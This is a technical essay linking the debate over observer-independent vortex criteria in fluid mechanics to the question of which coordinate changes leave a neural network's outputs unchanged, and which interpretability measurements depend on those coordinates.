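In *Can vortex criteria be objectivized?* (2021), Haller argued that the steadiest-frame repair can never be objective. Theisel, Rautek and colleagues replied in *Vortex Criteria Can Be Objectivized by Unsteadiness Minimization* (2021) that his proof was wrong. Theisel and Günther, who both co-wrote the reply, were defending their own work.

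As they report it, Haller's argument starts with a steady flow *v*₀ and two observers who rotate relative to each other. Each sees an unsteady flow, searches for the steadiest frame, and arrives back at *v*₀. The definition of objectivity requires that if one observer obtains the vector field *v*, the other obtains **Q**ᵀ*v*, where the rotation **Q** changes over time. But both obtained the same steady field, with no rotation between them, so Haller concluded that the result was not objective.

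Theisel and colleagues answer that the definition of objectivity requires the vectors to differ by **Q**ᵀ only when the positions satisfy *x* = **Q***y* + *b*. After the search, both observers are using the coordinates of the steadiest frame, so their positions are identical and the condition doesn't hold. To test for objectivity, each observer must first convert the result back into their own coordinates.

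There is more than one way to do that. Moving each arrow to its place in the observer's coordinates without turning it gives a field that isn't objective. Reversing the whole change of frame just restores the unsteady flow that the observer started with, which isn't objective either. What works is to move and turn the arrows but not add back the velocity that comes from the frame's own motion. The result is

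$$\hat v = v - u$$

where *u* is the velocity, as the observer measures it, of points that are fixed in the steadiest frame. A different observer would measure both velocities differently, but the terms for the observer's own drift and turning are the same in *v* and *u*, so they cancel and leave only the rotation **Q**ᵀ. In flow A, for example, the observer who doesn't turn finds *w* = 4 and a steadiest frame that turns at rate 2, which accounts for all of the vorticity. An observer turning at rate 1 finds *w* = 2 and a steadiest frame turning at rate 1, and is also left with zero.

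The theorem requires the steadiest frame to be unique, apart from a fixed rotation and shift. Under that condition, the reply is right about the definition. The argument attributed to Haller shows that the optimized field doesn't follow the rule for vectors when written in the steadiest frame's coordinates, but that rule doesn't apply to a comparison made in those coordinates.

Haller also had physical objections, which Theisel and colleagues set aside because they go beyond the definition of objectivity. According to *An Objective Measure of Unsteadiness*, one was that the change of frame is generally nonlinear, so the method treats some parts of the flow differently from others. In their reply, Theisel and colleagues acknowledge that no observer would measure *v̂* as the fluid's velocity, and they advise against tracing particle paths in it. Their argument didn't settle the matter for everyone,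 since *An Objective Measure of Unsteadiness*, published four years later, repeats Haller's conclusion and cites the reply alongside it.

### The *Q*ₛ-criterion

In 2025, Pedergnana and Kogelbauer proposed a repair based on how the strain changes over time. If the strain axes merely turn, with a spin matrix Ω, then ∂*S*/∂*t* = Ω*S* + *S*Ωᵀ. In a real flow no single matrix accounts for the change everywhere, so they look for the matrix *T* that leaves the smallest remainder

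$$\mathring S = \frac{\partial S}{\partial t} - TS - ST^T$$

They minimize the average of ‖*S̊*‖² over a chosen region, which gives one *T* for the whole flow at each moment. They then subtract *T* from the velocity gradient and compute *Q* as usual:

$$Q_s = \tfrac12\left(\|W - \mathrm{skew}\,T\|^2 - \|S - \mathrm{symm}\,T\|^2\right)$$

where skew *T* and symm *T* are the antisymmetric and symmetric parts of *T*. In the linear flow the remainder can be made exactly zero, with

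$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\frac{C}{2} \\ \frac{C}{2} & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_s = \frac{(w-C)^2}{4} - 1$$

Subtracting *T* turns *w* into *w* − *C*, so *Q*ₛ is −1 in flow A and 3 in flow B, which classifies both flows correctly. Two flows with identical velocities at one instant no longer get the same classification, because ∂*S*/∂*t* differs between them. The method therefore needs at least two snapshots close together in time, but it doesn't need to track particles.

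Pedergnana and Kogelbauer also tested *Q*ₛ on three sets of simulated data. For air flowing past a heated cylinder and for the wind behind the research ship *Tangaroa*, they compared the edges of the *Q*ₛ regions with a map of how fast neighbouring particles separate, computed from the particles' paths. The edges mostly followed the ridges of that map, while the ordinary *Q* marked many regions that had no counterpart in it. For Hurricane Isabel (2003), they used the first few hours of the data, which was too short a period to trace particles backwards, so they compared *Q*ₛ with the distribution of rain, snow and soft hail instead and found a close match.

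These results are encouraging, but the comparisons are contours drawn over maps, with no score for how well they agree. Precipitation is also only a rough stand-in for particle paths, since raindrops fall and don't follow the air exactly. The authors note that the cylinder flow has no rigorous definition of a vortex to compare with.

### Objective and still wrong

Objectivity is necessary for a vortex criterion but not sufficient. A criterion that classified every flow as having no vortex would be objective, because all observers would get the same result, but that result would be wrong whenever there was a vortex.

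This has happened with actual repairs. The table shows their results on the linear flows. The second column gives the quantity that replaces *w*, and the criterion detects a vortex if the size of that quantity is greater than 2.

| Criterion | Replaces *w* with | Flow A (particles separate) | Flow B (particles circle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary *Q*, observer who doesn't turn | *w* | vortex (wrong) | no vortex (wrong) |
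| *Q* after subtracting the mean spin or the closest rigid motion | 0 | no vortex (right) | no vortex (wrong) |
| *Q*_US, observer who doesn't turn | *w* − 2*C* | vortex (wrong) | vortex (right) |
| *Q* with relative spin | *w* − *C* | no vortex (right) | vortex (right) |
| *Q*ₛ | *w* − *C* | no vortex (right) | vortex (right) |

Subtracting the closest rigid motion removes all the spin from a linear flow, whether or not the particles circle. Every observer gets the same answer, but that answer is wrong for flow B.

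*Q*_US comes from *An Objective Measure of Unsteadiness*, which fits a rotation to the changes in velocity rather than in strain. The paper presents it as objective, but under its own formula for the linear flow, the result depends on the observer. In flow A, the observer who doesn't turn gets |4 − 8| = 4, which counts as a vortex, while an observer turning at rate 2 measures *w* = 0 and *C* = 0 and gets no vortex.

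Yu and colleagues instead recover what an inertial observer would see. They pick a point where they know on physical grounds that the fluid has no vorticity in an inertial frame. Any vorticity that a turning observer measures there must come from the observer's motion, so they subtract it everywhere. In their two numerical tests, the relative error was at most about 10⁻⁷. But the inertial observer is wrong about flow B, so with this method every observer would make the same mistake.

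*Q*ₛ classifies the linear flows correctly, but in other flows its result depends on the region used to compute *T*. One of Pedergnana and Kogelbauer's examples adds a small, steady cubic term to the mirror image of flow A. Particles near the origin separate, so there is no vortex there. For a cubic term of strength 0.005, their formula for *T* on a square of side *L* implies that *Q*ₛ correctly indicates no vortex at the origin when *L* is below about 18.4. On a larger square, the steady cubic part dominates the average, *T* becomes too small, and *Q*ₛ incorrectly indicates a vortex.

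The *four-centres flow* is a more serious case. It is steady, with four vortices arranged symmetrically around the origin, where the fluid only strains and *Q* = −1. An observer who turns at rate 2 measures *Q* = 3 there and sees streamlines that suggest a single vortex. Pedergnana and Kogelbauer calculate that *T* is zero if this observer computes it over the whole plane, so nothing is subtracted and the false vortex remains. If the observer instead uses a very small square around the origin, *T* matches the rotation and all four vortices reappear.

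An observer who sees the flow as steady also gets *T* = 0, since the strain doesn't change, but this observer reaches the correct conclusion. So if both observers use the whole plane, they disagree about the origin, and *Q*ₛ is not objective. One step in the proof accounts for the turning of the observer's axes, but not for the fact that a point fixed in a moving observer's coordinates passes through different parts of the fluid. If the strain varies from place to place, this motion changes the strain at that point. The missing term is zero in the linear flow, where the strain is the same everywhere, and it disappears near the origin of the four-centres flow, where the observer's turning moves points very little.

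Pedergnana and Kogelbauer compute *T* over the whole flow, find the point where the remainder *S̊* is largest, and use a small box around that point as the region for recomputing *T*. They suggest sides of a few percent of the grid's length and leave the exact size to the user. This gives the right answer in the four-centres flow because the remainder is largest at the origin. But it still applies one *T* to the entire flow, and vortices that move differently may need different frames. Günther and colleagues therefore fit a separate frame at each point.

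### What carries over to neural networks

The dispute and the gap in the *Q*ₛ proof both show that a claim of invariance has to specify the group of observers and how to convert each observer's result to common coordinates for comparison. Similarly, two researchers who use different axes for the same layer of a network would have to convert their directions to shared axes before comparing them.

A repair also tends to replace the choice of observer with a new choice, such as the volume to average over, the region for *T* or the point with no vorticity. This is often an improvement, because researchers can report the new choice and vary it to see whether the result changes. Similarly, if someone removed the dependence on axes by measuring activations relative to their average, the new choice would be the data set, because the average depends on which inputs went into it.

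People could recognize the wrong verdicts on flow B because they knew how the particles moved, which they could work out without any vortex criterion. Disagreement between observers after the repair revealed none of these errors. A claim about features needs a similar check, independent of the method that found them. The natural place to look is the network's behaviour, which stays the same however one writes its activations.

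## Which changes of internal coordinates leave a network's outputs unchanged?

The coordinate changes that preserve a neural network's outputs depend on the operations just before and just after the activation being changed. One therefore has to work out the *symmetry group*, the full set of these changes, separately for each part of the network. In a fluid, by contrast, the same changes of observer apply everywhere.

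### Between two linear maps

The freedom to choose axes for word embeddings exists wherever an activation lies between two linear maps. If a network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*₁ and the result by a matrix *W*₂, then for any invertible matrix *M*,

$$W_2W_1x = (W_2M^{-1})(MW_1)x$$

Replacing *W*₁ with *MW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*M*⁻¹ leaves the network's outputs unchanged but changes the intermediate activation from *W*₁*x* to *MW*₁*x*. Since *M* can stretch and shear as well as rotate, the outputs don't determine the activations' coordinates, their lengths or the angles between them. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) points out that a single neuron in such a network could represent any feature.

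Attention allows such changes in two places. Each of the several *heads* in an attention module computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position in the text. The dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much information moves between them. Multiplying all queries by *M*ᵀ and all keys by *M*⁻¹ leaves every dot product the same. The head then averages the values and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which can be adjusted to undo any invertible linear change to the values. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the output of attention determines only the product of the value and output matrices, not either matrix alone.

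Many language models use *rotary position embeddings*, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position in the text. A change of query and key coordinates must be compatible with all of these rotations to leave the outputs unchanged, and most changes are not. As *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes, one can still multiply a head's queries by a positive number and divide its keys by the same number. Rotary embeddings do not affect which changes of coordinates are allowed for the values.

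### At an elementwise function

Applying a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately removes most of the freedom to change coordinates without changing the network's outputs. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees anticlockwise gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). ReLU therefore gives a different result when applied in the rotated coordinates.

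Changing the later weights can't correct this difference. In the original axes, ReLU sends the points (1, −1) and (0, −2) to (1, 0) and (0, 0). In the rotated axes, it sends both to the same point, so no later layer can give them different outputs.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which changes do survive. A change *A* before the function σ is harmless if some matrix *B* after it has the same effect:

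$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The next layer's weights can then absorb the inverse of *B*. With ReLU, this works for reordering neurons. It also works for multiplying a neuron by a positive number *c*, because ReLU(*cx*) = *c* ReLU(*x*). It doesn't work for multiplying by a negative number, because ReLU(−*x*) is positive only where ReLU(*x*) is zero.

Mixing two neurons also fails. Suppose ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) were equal to *b*₁ReLU(*x*₁) + *b*₂ReLU(*x*₂) for fixed numbers *b*₁ and *b*₂. The input (1, 0) requires *b*₁ = 1, but the input (1, −1) requires *b*₁ = 0. Reordering and positive rescaling are therefore the only linear changes that work for every ReLU layer. A particular network may allow others. For example, changing the outgoing weights of a neuron that never activates has no effect on the outputs.

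Other activation functions allow different changes. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, allows only reordering the neurons. A bell-shaped curve also allows flipping the sign of any neuron's input, because the curve is symmetric.

For ReLU, Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse. The permitted changes map the neuron axes onto one another, and the only other directions with this property are their opposites, so the symmetry group alone determines the axes. A hidden ReLU layer therefore has a privileged basis in a precise sense, because the network's outputs fix the neuron axes, though not the order or units of the neurons.

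Llama and similar language models use a gated function called SwiGLU. Each hidden neuron's activation is the product of a gate, which has passed through a nonlinear function, and a linear function of the input. *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes that multiplying the linear factor by a constant and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged. The constant can be negative, so the sign of the neuron's activation is only a convention.

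### The residual stream in its stored form

Every module reads from the residual stream and writes to it through linear maps. If nothing else acted on the stream, any invertible *M* would preserve the outputs, provided that every module used the same one. But transformers also normalize the stream, usually just before each read. The more common method in recent models is *RMSNorm*:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

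Here γ is a list of learned *gains*, one for each coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The older *LayerNorm* first subtracts the coordinates' average from each coordinate, and adds a learned offset at the end.

Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that when a network keeps its gains as separate parameters, the only rotations and reflections of the stream compatible with RMSNorm are those that reorder the coordinates, flip the sign of any of them, or do both. Reordering is also compatible with LayerNorm, but the signs can only be flipped all at once.

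A two-dimensional example shows how the gains block other rotations. With gains of 2 and 1, RMSNorm turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), since the denominator is 1. Rotating (1, 1) clockwise by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), and the denominator is still 1. The gains turn this into (2.83, 0), and rotating back gives (2, 2) instead of (2, 1). If the gains were equal, the two results would agree. So a rotation can mix two coordinates only if they have the same gain in every normalization along the stream. Sweeney checked five public models and found up to 345 coordinates in a single layer that shared a gain with another coordinate, but no pair that had equal gains in every normalization.

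Flipping a coordinate's sign before RMSNorm has the same effect as flipping it afterwards, because RMSNorm squares the coordinates before adding them. This isn't true of LayerNorm, which subtracts the coordinates' average, and that average depends on their signs. For example, without gains and offsets, LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). If we flip the second coordinate first, LayerNorm turns (3, −1) into (1, −1) as well, and flipping the second coordinate back gives (1, 1) instead of (1, −1).

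Two RMSNorm models can therefore have identical outputs even if coordinate 17 of one is coordinate 203 of the other with its sign flipped. Sweeney tested the theorem by applying random permitted changes to seven models, and the output scores changed by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping the signs of coordinates independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed the scores by as much as 106.

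The theorem covers only changes that preserve length. Multiplying the whole stream by one constant also leaves the outputs unchanged, apart from the effect of ε, because normalization divides the constant out.

### Why rotations return

The gains block rotations only because the network stores them separately. The next operation after normalization is always a linear map *W*, so one can multiply the gains into it, replacing *W* with *W* diag(γ), where diag(γ) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The outputs stay the same, and the remaining normalization only divides the stream by a number that depends on its length. For any rotation or reflection *R*,

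$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Rh) = R\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$$

One rotates the stream by multiplying every matrix that writes to it by *R* and every matrix that reads from it by *R*ᵀ. Engineers do this to reduce the memory and computation that models need. *SliceGPT* (2024) rotates the stream to axes chosen from sample data and then deletes part of the network. Only the deletion changes the outputs. *QuaRot* (2024) also rotates the stream, which removes extreme values from the activations so that each number fits in four bits.

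LayerNorm also subtracts the average, which removes the part of the stream that lies along the *all-ones direction*, (1, 1, …, 1). *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that, with the gains absorbed, a rotation is compatible with this step only if it keeps the all-ones direction in place or reverses it. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, that still allows any rotation within the other 4,095. LayerNorm without gains therefore singles out one direction, which is not a coordinate axis. SliceGPT builds the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which allows every rotation.

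The conversion preserves the outputs but can affect later training. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* explains that changing a writing matrix along the all-ones direction has no effect on LayerNorm's output. In the converted network, the same change alters the stream's length and so affects every later normalization.

All of this assumes one rotation for the entire stream. SliceGPT allows a different rotation at each block, but the network then needs an extra matrix between blocks to convert from one set of axes to the next. Without these matrices, we can meaningfully ask whether a direction at layer 3 is the same as one at layer 10.

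The table collects the groups, taking each part separately.

| Activation | Changes that preserve the outputs |
|---|---|
| Values in an attention head | any invertible linear map |
| Queries and keys, no rotary embeddings | any invertible linear map |
| Queries and keys, rotary embeddings | rescaling a whole head, and the few maps compatible with the turns |
| Hidden layer with ReLU | reordering, positive rescaling of each neuron |
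| Hidden layer with sigmoid | reordering |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, separate gains | reordering, any sign flips |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm, separate gains | reordering, one sign flip for all coordinates |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, absorbed gains | any rotation or reflection |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm, absorbed gains | rotations and reflections that keep the all-ones direction, up to sign |

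The same residual stream appears four times, so one has to decide which group a claim should respect. Sweeney presents the theorem as a fact about networks as stored, not about everything that their outputs determine. Once the gains are absorbed into the weight matrices, one can't recover them, because one could factor any other set of non-zero gains out of the same matrices. A claim about the function a network computes should therefore hold under every rotation of the stream. The smaller group suits work on individual coordinates of a stored model, such as setting ten of them to zero. Sweeney proves that reordering and sign flips are the only rotations and reflections that always turn such an edit into another edit of ten coordinates.

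### What equal outputs imply at the final layer

The results so far each show that a particular change of coordinates leaves the outputs unchanged. An objective account of features also requires knowing how different two networks' activations can be when their outputs are the same.

For the final layer there is a complete answer. Let *z*(*x*) be the last activation for input *x*, a vector of *d* numbers, and let *U* be the matrix that turns it into one score for each possible next word. A second model has *z*′ and *U*′. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, assume that both last activations have the same dimension *d*, that the vectors *z*(*x*) span all *d* dimensions, that both matrices have rank *d*, and that the scores are equal:

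$$U'z'(x) = U\,z(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Then there is exactly one invertible matrix *B* such that

$$z'(x) = B\,z(x), \qquad U' = U B^{-1}$$

The proof uses a matrix *L* for which *LU*′ is the identity, which exists because *U*′ has rank *d*. Multiplying both sides of the first equation by *L* gives *z*′(*x*) = *LUz*(*x*), so *z*′(*x*) = *Bz*(*x*) for every input, with *B* = *LU*. Substituting this into the first equation gives *U*′*Bz*(*x*) = *Uz*(*x*), and since the vectors *z*(*x*) span the space, *U*′*B* = *U*. If *B* were not invertible, *U* would have rank less than *d*, contrary to the assumption.

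Without the rank condition, *U*′ could map some directions to zero, and the second model could store anything in those directions without affecting the scores. The condition is mild for language models, which have far more possible next words than dimensions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved a closely related result in 2021.

Lee and Kondor extend the theorem to models that also add a learned constant to each score, whose activations may differ by a shift as well as a linear map. If the models agree only on probabilities, the rows of *U* and *U*′ may also differ by a common vector, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Real models never agree exactly, so Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which similar scores imply nearly linear alignment. The closeness of the alignment depends on *U*, because if changing the activations in some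 direction barely changes the scores, two models' activations can differ greatly in that direction while their outputs stay similar.

The theorem allows *B* to stretch and shear, so networks with equal outputs can differ in lengths and angles at the final layer. One can still read off the same properties from each with a linear formula, and Lee and Kondor use this fact to design probes.

No comparable result holds for earlier layers. Two networks could both compute *a*² − *b*², one by squaring *a* and *b* and then subtracting, the other by multiplying *a* + *b* by *a* − *b*. No linear map turns *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* into *a*² and *b*². Symmetry groups describe the ways of rewriting one computation, so they don't relate these two networks, which reach the same output by different computations.

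### Are hidden neurons better than random directions?

The architecture of a hidden ReLU layer distinguishes its axes from other directions, but only experiments can show whether training puts meaningful features along them, and early experiments conflicted. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated random directions in an image classifier's activation space were as coherent as those for single neurons, which suggested that neurons were no more meaningful than random directions.

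In 2017, Bau and colleagues replaced this visual judgement with a score. Their method, Network Dissection, compares each neuron's response with human labels for objects, textures and other concepts, and counts the neurons that closely match a label. The count fell as they gradually rotated a layer of the image classifier AlexNet away from its own axes.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test to find out whether ReLU was responsible. Rotation again reduced the number of matching neurons in a standard ResNet-50, another image classifier. It did not reduce the number in a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it increased the number in ConvNeXt, which also lacks that ReLU. This supports the prediction from symmetry, although the networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching neurons before rotation, so there was less room for a fall.

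*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) separates the effect of the activation function from that of the neuron axes more directly, by using activation functions that act along other directions. Bird trained small networks with these functions to compress and rebuild images, then counted the activations inside a narrow cone as the cone rotated. After training, the activations clustered around the directions along which the function acted, not around the neuron axes. The layer under study had no such function directly before it, so the clustering came from the learned weights. In these networks, at least, neuron axes are special only because people normally apply the activation function along them.

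To test how much a network depends on its choice of axes, Brown and colleagues rotated a layer of a trained image classifier just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. When they did this to successive layers, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights. This confirms that ReLU makes the choice of axes matter. It doesn't show that the original axes represent human concepts, because a rotation changes which information ReLU discards, whether or not anyone can interpret that information.

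They also tested whether training always produces the same axes. They trained pairs of networks from different seeds, matched their neurons one to one as well as possible, and measured the correlation between matched neurons. The correlation hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones, except in the narrowest networks. Many different sets of axes therefore lead to the same accuracy. When two networks shared their first two blocks, the later neurons matched much better, which suggests that chance events early in the network determine the axes in the rest of it.

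*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that separately trained image classifiers have axes aligned above chance. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' apparently opposite finding, because the benchmarks differ. *Soft Matching Distance* defines chance using the same network after a random rotation, whereas Brown and colleagues used untrained networks and a perfect match as their benchmarks. Neurons from different runs can match better than random directions and still be far from copies of one another. Godfrey and colleagues found a similarly partial match when they joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Allowing only reordering and rescaling at the join lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer, while a general linear join barely lowered it.

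*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes that the partial match arises because hard tasks have few good solutions, which pushes networks towards the same individual units. If so, agreement should grow with task difficulty, a prediction that these small image-classification experiments hardly test.

### Special axes in the residual stream

The residual stream has no elementwise function, and once the gains are absorbed, any rotation of it preserves the outputs. Even so, Dettmers and colleagues found in 2022 that its axes are not arbitrary in large transformers, where a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other.

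In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters. They measured the *kurtosis* of each activation's coordinates, which equals 3 for a bell curve and is high when a few values are extreme. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates would follow a bell curve. The kurtosis was far above 3, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random.

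They then ruled out two explanations. LayerNorm depends on the axes, but extreme values also appeared in a model whose normalization doesn't. Computers round each coordinate separately, which might also favour some axes, but rotating the finished model barely affected its accuracy. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the modules. It performed as well as the original, its stream had a kurtosis of 3, and the extreme values appeared in the modules' own axes instead. So the extreme values arise from the axes in which the network stores its weights, and the network can perform well without them.

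The remaining possible cause was *Adam*, the standard training algorithm for transformers, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In its first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, so a gradient of (3, 1) leads to a step along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (3.16, 0), the step is parallel to the gradient. Plain gradient descent, or SGD, makes each step proportional to the gradient, so it takes the same path however the axes are rotated.

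Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed the privileged basis to Adam. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this on a model with 12 million parameters, trained on children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value. With SGD, it stayed at the bell-curve value, although the model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam is the cause in a small model. Nobody has shown the same contrast at the scale of current models, where such slow training would be very expensive.

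Extreme values show that some axes are unusual, but not that they represent anything. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in 12 language models. For each unit of one model, they found the coordinate of another model's stream that correlated with it best on some sentences, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after a random rotation. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation, and the original axes gave the higher correlation in every comparison.

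They found gaps of similar size, between 0.02 and 0.05, when they matched coordinates to linguistic properties such as grammatical correctness and how strongly a word evokes the senses. A rotation chosen to maximize the match did much better than the original axes for every model and every target. In Pythia models, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during training, so little of it comes from the architecture. They had to leave out a few tokens whose enormous activations had inflated the results. A random rotation mixes any huge coordinate into all the others, so extreme values alone can make the original axes look better.

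They call the axes "partially canonical". The effect is consistent, but the correlation falls only from 0.27 to 0.25, so most of what the coordinates share with other models survives a random rotation. Sweeney compared two separately trained models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and also found little correspondence between individual coordinates. Even with the best reordering and sign flips, predicting one model's activations from the other's was less accurate than guessing the average, and only 15 of 1,536 coordinates had a stable partner. By contrast, models further trained from the same parent keep almost all of its coordinates.

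### Special is not the same as meaningful

The case for neurons is strongest inside the MLP layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of coordinates that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They kept the chosen coordinates, set the others to their average values, and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They needed about 100 times fewer coordinates when they used the layers' hidden neurons than when they used the vectors those layers write to the residual stream. With a better selection method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which is as compact as a description in SAE latents.

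One would expect this pattern if the elementwise function makes hidden neurons useful units and the stream has no such units. But the measure only shows how few neurons matter for a task. It doesn't show whether each neuron has one meaning, since a neuron among the 200 for verbs can do something unrelated in other sentences.

Comparisons with random directions are similarly limited, because a random direction is a weak baseline. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) chose directions by grouping similar activations from an early layer of a ResNet-50, then scored each direction by how alike the five images that activated it most were. By this score, the chosen directions were more interpretable than the layer's 256 neurons. The score is only a rough substitute for human judgement, but the result fits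 what superposition predicts, since a layer in superposition has more features than axes. Elhage and colleagues noted in their work on superposition that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee it.

A basis can therefore be special to a network without its axes being meaningful. ReLU fixes the axes of a hidden layer even if every neuron responds to many unrelated things, and Adam can make some coordinates of the stream stand out in a network that would work as well without them. Similarly, in fluid mechanics, the inertial observer is special to the laws of motion but is wrong about flows A and B.

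## Which measurements change when only the coordinates change?

A rotating observer can get a different value of *Q* for the same flow. The closest equivalent test for a neural network is to rewrite its weights in new coordinates, check that its outputs haven't changed, and repeat a measurement. Any change in the result must then come from the coordinates. Some common measurements change under this test, some don't, and for others it depends on which coordinate changes are allowed.

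### A component count that depends on the axes

In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) applied the test to *parallel analysis*, a method for counting the significant components in a set of activations. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the method is meant to separate directions with real structure from those that could be noise.

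Let *X* be a table of activations with one row for each of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) and one column for each coordinate, after subtracting each column's average. The diagonal of the covariance matrix *S* = *X*ᵀ*X*/*n* contains the variance of each coordinate. The eigenvalues of *S*, called the *spectrum*, are the variances along the principal components, the perpendicular directions that best capture the spread of the data. Shuffling each column separately keeps every coordinate's values but breaks the links between coordinates, so recomputing the eigenvalues afterward shows how large they would be if the coordinates were unrelated. Starting with the largest eigenvalue, one keeps each component whose eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the eigenvalues from the shuffled data, and stops at the first that doesn't.

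A rotation *R* turns *S* into *R*ᵀ*SR*, which has the same eigenvalues. The average covariance of the shuffled data is just the diagonal of the original matrix, and this does change:

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{shuffled}}] = \mathrm{diag}(S) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{diag}(R^T S R)$$

Suppose the activations vary along a single direction, with a variance of 4. If that direction is the first axis, only one column has nonzero entries, and shuffling it leaves the covariance unchanged. The observed and reference eigenvalues are both 4, so the count of eigenvalues above the reference is zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees splits the variance into 2 for each of two columns. The observed eigenvalue is still 4, but shuffling now removes the correlation between the columns. With many tokens, the reference falls to about 2 and the count becomes one. The *Q*-criterion has the same flaw, since it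 compares objective strain with observer-dependent spin.

Karasan then tested whether this affects a practical decision. Developers often give a language model retrieved documents along with a question, and want to know whether the documents contain the evidence needed to answer it. The test pipeline finds the significant components of the documents' activations, measures how much of the answer's activations lies within them, and accepts the documents if the score reaches a threshold. The experiment used five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and three kinds of source: financial filings, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. Each model was given five random rotations, and each rotation was tested on all three kinds of source, for a total of 75 comparisons. In checks on sample prompts, the rotated models produced the same text as the originals.

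Rotation changed the component count in a median of 79% of contexts and changed a median of 26% of decisions. The counts typically moved by only 2, from a median of 39. The threshold came from the original coordinates, so refitting it after each rotation might have prevented some of the changed decisions. But no threshold can correct the reversals in a median of 10% of questions, where rotation changed whether the context with the evidence scored higher than the one without it.

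Randomness in the shuffling doesn't explain the changes. With a new seed and no rotation, 74 of 1,200 counts changed, and no decisions did. The pipeline also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which depends on the axes and can alter the spectrum. Another control removed this step, making the spectrum exactly the same before and after rotation. Even then, 1,141 of 1,200 counts changed, so the shuffled reference must be responsible.

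The failure depends on allowing every rotation. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs only reorders the diagonal of *S*, so the count stays the same apart from random variation in the shuffles. For an RMSNorm model with separately stored gains, those are the only rotations and reflections available. One could therefore defend the count as a fact about the model as stored, but not about the function it computes.

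### Can a better reference fix it?

Karasan proved that any replacement for the shuffle has to give something up. A reference procedure that uses only *X* can't have all three of these properties:

- It keeps the exact set of values in each coordinate.
- It rotates with the data, so that rotated activations produce a rotated reference.
- It changes the covariance, without which there would be nothing to compare.

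The proof uses a rotation to make any chosen direction the first axis. In those coordinates, the first property makes the reference's values along that direction match the data's, and the second property implies that they also match in the original coordinates. The reference therefore matches the data along every direction. Cramér and Wold proved that two sets of points that match along every direction are the same set, so the reference is the original rows in a different order and has the same covariance as the data.

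One way to avoid this is to give up the exact values, for instance by drawing random numbers from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. The theorem doesn't cover LayerNorm models, whose rotations must preserve the all-ones direction, but a separate example shows that the count can change from zero to one in those models too.

The experiment also included two scores built from dot products between activations, which rotations preserve. One keeps the fewest components that account for 90% of the variance, and the other uses all components but gives less weight to weak ones. Rotation changed these scores by at most 0.00000006, which is rounding error. The median probability that a context with evidence scored above one without it was 0.70 and 0.71 for these two scores, and 0.70 for parallel analysis. Making the score independent of the axes therefore didn't make it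 worse at separating the two kinds of context here, although none of the scores did much better than the model's own probability for the answer, at 0.69.

### Converting vectors and coordinate lists

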